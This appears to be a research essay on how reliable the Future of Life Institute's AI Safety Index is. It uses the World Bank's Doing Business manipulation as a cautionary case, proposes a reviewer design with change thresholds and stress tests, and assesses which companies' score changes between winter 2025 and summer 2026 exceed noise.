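Once people have something to gain from a score, they may improve the score without improving what it measures. The Future of Life Institute lists ways for companies to raise their future grades "with relatively modest effort". Much of the advice, such as testing models before staff use them widely, would probably make the companies safer. But a company could also publish a whistleblower policy and ignore it. Reviewers seem to have noticed something like this at Meta, which had a reasonable policy on paper but enforced an agreement that stopped someone from criticising the company.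 Reviewers using a fixed checklist might have missed that, which is a good argument for leaving them some discretion.

Discretion can also make an index easier for insiders to manipulate. The best-documented case is Doing Business, the World Bank's ranking of countries by how easy their regulations make it to run a company. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) examined it for the Bank's board in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*.

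In October 2017, China was about to fall from 78th to 85th in the World Bank's Doing Business ranking. Chinese officials had complained about their country's rank, and the Bank was negotiating with its member countries for more capital. Aides to the Bank's president first had staff look for a change of method that would raise China's rank. Adding Hong Kong's data would have lifted China to 70th, but the Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, rejected this for political reasons. Using only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results would have helped other countries too.

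Staff then looked for data points they could plausibly defend changing. One concerned the effect of a Chinese law, which experts disputed. Changing three such data points raised China's score by nearly a point and put it back in 78th place. Indicators based on judgment are suited to this kind of manipulation because an honest expert could have given the new answer. China's recovery also shows that a small change in score can change a rank considerably when many cases have similar scores.

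For the 2020 edition, Simeon Djankov, a founder of the report who was then a director at the Bank, brought forward a change of method after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. Djankov maintained that the change made the report more accurate. Staff said that the Bank didn't introduce changes so late, but nobody could produce a written rule against it.

Georgieva rejected the findings about her role, according to Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*. Machen and colleagues found no proof that the president, Jim Yong Kim, had directly ordered improper changes. The World Bank (2021) discontinued the ranking the day after receiving their report.

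The Bank also sold advice to governments that wanted to improve their rankings, which an external panel called "an apparent conflict of interest" (Bloomberg 2021). The panel also wanted to limit countries' efforts to manipulate their scores (Shalal 2021). SaferAI's help with G42's safety framework creates a similar conflict on a much smaller scale, though there is no evidence that it altered a score.

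Machen and colleagues recommended written procedures, independent audits and keeping draft rankings within the team until they are final. They also suggested giving outside researchers the underlying data. Such checks would be harder for the AI Safety Index than for Doing Business, because outsiders could not detect a change to one reviewer's confidential grade.

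## Designing an AI index and testing it before use

Machen and colleagues recommended written procedures after the manipulation of Doing Business. An AI index needs them too. The organiser should settle the design, the tests and the rule for announcing changes before seeing any grades. The design here has nine companies and seven reviewers, like the latest AI Safety Index, so that the two are easy to compare.

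### The design, step by step

The organiser starts by writing down the trait the index will measure. A workable definition is how well a company's practices protect the public from severe harm by its current models, given how dangerous those models are. Under this definition, the main result is the capability-adjusted score, with the fixed-standard score reported beside it. Reviewers can use a company's disclosures as evidence, but disclosure alone earns no points. The definition also excludes indicators that reward agreement with the organiser. The AI Safety Index has included such an indicator since winter 2025, when the Future of Life Institute started to count whether companies endorsed its own statement on superintelligence.

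The next step is to separate countable from judged indicators. Two research assistants independently code the countable ones, which the organiser publishes in a table of their own. Reviewers grade only what needs judgment, and they grade each question separately. Six questions are probably enough:

- how well the company tests for dangerous capabilities;
- how independent the outside testing is;
- how well it prevents misuse and theft of its models;
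- how it responds to incidents;
- whether anyone can stop a release;
- whether its plan for controlling more capable models is credible.

Every reviewer grades every company on every question, so no question has a stricter panel than another. Each reviewer therefore gives 54 grades. Reviewers should be paid, commit to at least three editions, and leave one at a time. Turnover has been faster at the AI Safety Index. Two of its eight reviewers from winter 2025 had left by summer 2026, and only four people served on all of the last three panels.

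Reviewers also grade three vignettes per question, each at two levels of model capability, and six evidence files from the previous edition. The vignettes should be compulsory from the first edition. V-Dem lacked the resources to develop vignettes alongside its first surveys, and Pemstein and colleagues note that some coders had left before they could rate them.

With so few grades, the best model is a simple one that adjusts for strictness and then corrects for any drift that the vignettes reveal. The organiser also publishes the plain average. If one result shows a company getting better and the other shows it getting worse, readers should know that the result depends on the correction.

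The organiser then publishes the individual grades under pseudonyms, along with an interval around each score. V-Dem gives 68% intervals in its main dataset and states in its codebook when the model for a variable has failed a technical check. The organiser of an AI index should likewise report the stress tests that the index fails.

Finally, before reviewers open the evidence, the organiser publishes a rule for when it will announce a change. For example, it could announce a rise or fall only if the change is larger than chance would plausibly produce and passes every stress test. It would report any other result as "no clear change", even if the company's letter grade had changed.

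How long this takes depends on the length of the files. The grading sheets for the latest AI Safety Index fill about 85 pages, roughly a page and a half per company and domain, so 20 minutes per file seems a reasonable guess.

| Task | Amount per reviewer | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the instructions, answering factual questions about the files, setting weights | | 2 |
| Grading current files | 54, at 20 minutes each | 18 |
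| Grading vignettes | 36, at 5 minutes each | 3 |
| Regrading old files | 6, at 20 minutes each | 2 |
| Exchanging evidence and grading again where reviewers disagree | | 3 |
| Total | | 28 |

The panel needs 196 hours in total. The last three tasks, which check for drift and mistakes, take each reviewer 8 hours, adding 40% to the 20 hours of ordinary grading.

### How large must a change be?

Even if nothing changes at a company, its average will differ a little between editions. How much it differs depends on the spread of the reviewers' grades and on how consistent each reviewer is. For a panel of *n* people who all stay, chance alone will produce a change larger than this only 5% of the time:

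*threshold = 1.96 × s × √(2(1 - r) / n)*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of reviewers' overall grades for the same company, and *r* is the correlation between their grades in one edition and the next. If *s* is 0.7, which is the gap between a B and a C+, and *r* is 0.8, the threshold for seven reviewers is 0.33 points. If the organiser replaces the whole panel with an independent one, *r* is 0 and the threshold rises to 0.73.

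These values of *s* and *r* are assumptions, because the Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' grades confidential. The table shows how much these values matter.

| Standard deviation of grades | Same panel, correlation 0.8 | Same panel, correlation 0.5 | Independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| 1.0 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 1.05 |

Keeping reviewers is therefore much more useful than adding new ones. With *s* at 0.7, an organiser who replaced every reviewer each time would need 35 to match the precision of seven who stayed.

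A real change can fall below the threshold and be labelled "no clear change". With the same seven reviewers, a company's practice would have to get worse by about 0.47 points for the organiser to have an 80% chance of detecting the decline.

An organiser who estimates the spread from the seven reviewers' own grades should use a multiplier of 2.45 instead of 1.96, which raises the threshold from 0.33 to 0.41. Correcting for drift with 18 vignettes adds random error that raises the threshold by only about 0.01.

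The interval around a single score is wider than the threshold for a change, because a reviewer's constant strictness affects the score but cancels out when measuring a change. With a standard deviation of 0.7, the 95% interval for seven reviewers is the score plus or minus 0.52. Anthropic's score of 2.66 would have an interval from about 2.1 to 3.2, or from a C to a B.

### Seven stress tests

Each test tries to make a reported change disappear, or to create a false one.

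| Test | Procedure | Failing result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop each reviewer | Recalculate all changes seven times, leaving out a different reviewer each time | An announced change falls below the threshold |
| Replace one reviewer | Replace each reviewer in turn with an invented one who grades a full point lower in the new edition | A new fall passes the threshold, or an announced rise no longer does |
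| Inject a shift in standards | Lower all the new grades by 0.5, including those for vignettes and old files; then lower only the companies' grades | The first run changes a company's corrected score, or the second fails to lower it by 0.5 |
| Rescore old evidence | Mix six files from the last edition with the new ones, remove the dates, and have reviewers grade them all | The old files' average differs from last time by more than 0.17 |
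| Remove new indicators | Recalculate using only questions that were in both editions | An announced change falls below the threshold |
| Treat non-response as missing | Remove survey answers from every company's files in both editions and have reviewers grade those files | An announced change falls below the threshold |
| Mask company names | Have each reviewer grade about half the companies without names | Masked and named grades differ by more than 0.35 on average |

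The 0.17 figure is based on an assumed typical random error of 0.4 points in a single grade, as in the earlier vignette example. The 0.35 figure comes from the earlier calculation for seven reviewers. The organiser should also check each company separately.

Replacing one of seven reviewers with someone a full point harsher lowers the average by 0.14, and replacing two lowers it by 0.29. Neither change alone would pass the threshold of 0.33, but the smaller one would turn a fall of 0.20 into one of 0.34. If a new reviewer is equally harsh on all nine companies, the strictness adjustment removes about nine-tenths of the effect. The adjustment does little if the reviewer is harsh on only one company, because that looks the same as an informed opinion about the company.

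Replacing a reviewer affects scores more when the group is small. In winter 2025 the AI Safety Index required only three grades for each domain. Replacing one of three reviewers with someone a point harsher lowers a domain score by 0.33. Under the same assumptions, a domain score from three reviewers has to change by 0.50 if all three stay and by 1.12 if all three are replaced. Most changes in single domain grades are smaller than that.

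Injecting a shift can also reveal a problem with the grading scale. An F counts as 0, so a company with an F can't lose any more points. Mistral's overall score is 0.33, so even a drop to 0 would barely reach the threshold for a panel that stays the same. An index meant to measure decline among the weakest companies needs more grades at the bottom of the scale.

The organiser can run the first three tests on simulated grades before recruiting anyone. The other tests need real graders, so the organiser should run a pilot. If the seven reviewers grade three companies on all six questions, using evidence from two past dates, they will each have 36 files, or about 12 hours' work. The organiser shouldn't publish these grades. If a test fails during the pilot or earlier, the organiser can still rewrite the question or the instructions. If a test fails after publication, the organiser should at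 least not announce the change concerned.

### Which of the AI Safety Index's changes are real?

The summer 2026 edition was still current on the Future of Life Institute's website in early December. Its scorecard marks five of the eight returning companies as moving up or down a grade since winter 2025. Both editions also report numerical scores, which are more informative than the grades.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | Letter grade | Change without Current Harms (estimate) |
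|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | -0.01 | C+, C+ | -0.1 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | -0.03 | C+, C | -0.1 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | -0.07 | C, C | -0.1 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | -0.52 | D, F | -0.6 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | -0.24 | D, D- | -0.4 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | D, D+ | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | -0.55 | D, F | -0.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | -0.11 | D-, D- | -0.2 |

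Six reviewers graded in both editions, two left and one joined. If grades have a standard deviation of 0.7 and a reviewer's grades in the two editions have a correlation of 0.8, the threshold for a change in score with this mix of reviewers is about 0.43. Only the drops in xAI's and DeepSeek's scores exceed it, and neither would exceed the threshold of 0.73 for an independent panel.

Even these two results are uncertain, because they are the largest of eight changes. If no company had changed and the errors were independent, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one change would be significant at the 5% level. Allowing for this raises the threshold to 0.59, which neither change reaches. The falls at xAI and DeepSeek are probably more than noise, but the evidence isn't strong.

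The noise may be smaller than these assumptions imply. If it were this large and independent between companies, all three leaders' scores would stay within 0.07 points only about 2% of the time. Reviewers may disagree less than assumed, or be strict in some domains and lenient in others, so that their errors partly cancel. They may also remember their earlier grades and repeat them. If the noise is smaller, the changes at Meta and Z.ai could be real too.

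OpenAI's lower letter grade means very little, because its score fell by only 0.03, from 0.01 above the apparent C+ cut-off of 2.3 to 0.02 below it. If all seven reviewers graded every domain, raising about three of OpenAI's 42 grades by one step would restore the C+. xAI also narrowly missed a D-, but even a score of 0.7, the minimum for that grade, would have been a fall of 0.47, so its fall doesn't depend on the cut-off.

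The changes in rank are also weaker evidence than they seem. The Future of Life Institute highlights that Meta rose from sixth to fourth and that xAI fell from fourth to seventh. But in winter the companies in fourth to eighth place were only 0.19 points apart, so they were already nearly tied.

### New indicators and missing answers

Both new indicators are in the Current Harms domain, so outsiders can run a rough version of the test for new indicators by leaving that domain out. The estimates in the table's last column come from multiplying each overall change by six, subtracting the change in the Current Harms grade, and dividing by five. They are approximate because the institute publishes domain grades only as letters.

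In this test, xAI's score still falls by between 0.48 and 0.76 and DeepSeek's by between 0.46 and 0.60, allowing for the range of scores each letter grade could represent. The new indicators therefore don't explain either fall. Z.ai's fall grows from 0.24 to between 0.37 and 0.49, because its Current Harms grade rose from a D to a C-. A reader of the overall scores could easily miss that Z.ai did noticeably worse in most of the other domains.

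The test for missing answers is harder for outsiders to run. Between the two editions, xAI stopped answering the survey and Meta started, and these are the two companies whose changes in rank the institute highlights.

Sixteen of the survey's questions are about whistleblowing, and so are three of the four indicators under Governance and Accountability. xAI fell from a D to an F in that domain, and from a C to a D in Information Sharing, where answering the survey is itself an indicator. Its average across the other four domains fell by between 0.13 and 0.53 points, depending on the exact scores behind its letter grades. Not answering the survey may therefore explain much of xAI's fall or very little of it. The institute could find out by having reviewers regrade xAI's winter file without the survey answers.

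However, two other companies also fell from a D to an F in Governance and Accountability without a change in participation. Z.ai answered the survey both times and DeepSeek answered it neither time. Reviewers may have become less willing to give companies the benefit of the doubt when there was little evidence. In Risk Assessment, six of the eight companies also got a lower letter, and only Meta got a higher one. The cause could be stricter reviewers, more dangerous models or worse testing, and nobody can tell which without vignettes or regraded files.

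DeepSeek's score history is another reason to be careful. The Future of Life Institute gave it 0.37 in summer 2025. Its score rose by 0.65 in winter and then fell by 0.55, a net gain of 0.10 over the year. Z.ai's score also rose in winter, from 0.62 to 1.12.

In that edition the institute expanded the panel from six to eight and gave reviewers a new explanation of how Chinese regulation affects companies' behaviour. These changes may have raised the two Chinese companies' scores. But the explanation and both new reviewers were still there in summer 2026, so they don't easily explain why the scores fell again. Reviewers could regrade DeepSeek's files from all three editions in one sitting to find out whether grading was unusually generous in winter or DeepSeek's practice improved and then worsened.

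xAI's fall is easier to believe, because its score had been fairly stable at 1.23 and 1.17 before dropping to 0.65. The institute could reasonably announce it as a probable decline, with a note that xAI also stopped answering the survey. For the other seven returning companies, including DeepSeek, it should report no clear change.

### Cost, confidentiality and simplicity

Experts are busy, which is the most practical objection to more careful grading, so the institute could publish one careful edition of the AI Safety Index a year instead of two ordinary ones. Each reviewer would then work 28 hours a year instead of 40 (two editions at 20 hours each). Reviewers would need more than the ten days they had in winter 2025 to fit 28 hours of work around a job. Real changes would also have more time to build up over a year, so they would be more likely to exceed the noise.

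Yearly grades go out of date. The winter 2025 edition came out without covering GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, because evidence collection had ended on 8 November. An organiser can partly solve this by updating the countable indicators every few months, which takes none of the reviewers' time.

Confidentiality is a more serious problem. Reviewers may depend on AI companies for access to models, research funding or future jobs, and might grade less honestly if companies could tell which grades were theirs. Pseudonyms protect V-Dem's thousands of coders better than they would protect seven people whose names and opinions are public. If a label like "Reviewer G" first appears in the edition when one new person joins, readers can tell who it is. Withholding the newcomer's individual grades doesn't help if the average still includes them, because anyone can multiply the average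 by seven and subtract the other six grades.

The organiser can reduce this risk by shuffling the labels for every question and every edition. Readers could still see how much reviewers disagree, but couldn't follow one person's grades. They also couldn't calculate the correlation between editions, so the organiser would have to publish it, along with the average change among reviewers who stayed. An outside auditor could check these figures against the full data under a confidentiality agreement.

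Some reviewers may still be recognisable from an unusual grade. If they object, the organiser should publish only the spread of grades for each company. The spread is much less useful to outside researchers, but it would still let readers judge whether a change exceeds the noise.

The third objection is that the public wants a simple grade and will find intervals and adjusted scores confusing. A letter grade does get attention, which matters if the purpose is to put pressure on companies. But an organiser can keep the letters and still apply a strict rule to the arrows that mark changes. The summer 2026 scorecard would then have had at most two arrows instead of five, making it both simpler and more accurate.

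A strict rule can also miss a slow decline. A company that loses 0.1 points in every edition would never cross the threshold from one edition to the next, even though it would lose 0.6 points over six editions. The organiser should also compare each edition with the first, and raise the threshold for that comparison as the original reviewers leave.

The extra work is worth it for an index that reports trends. An organiser who can't do it could still publish a useful comparison of companies within one edition, but should leave out arrows showing change between editions.
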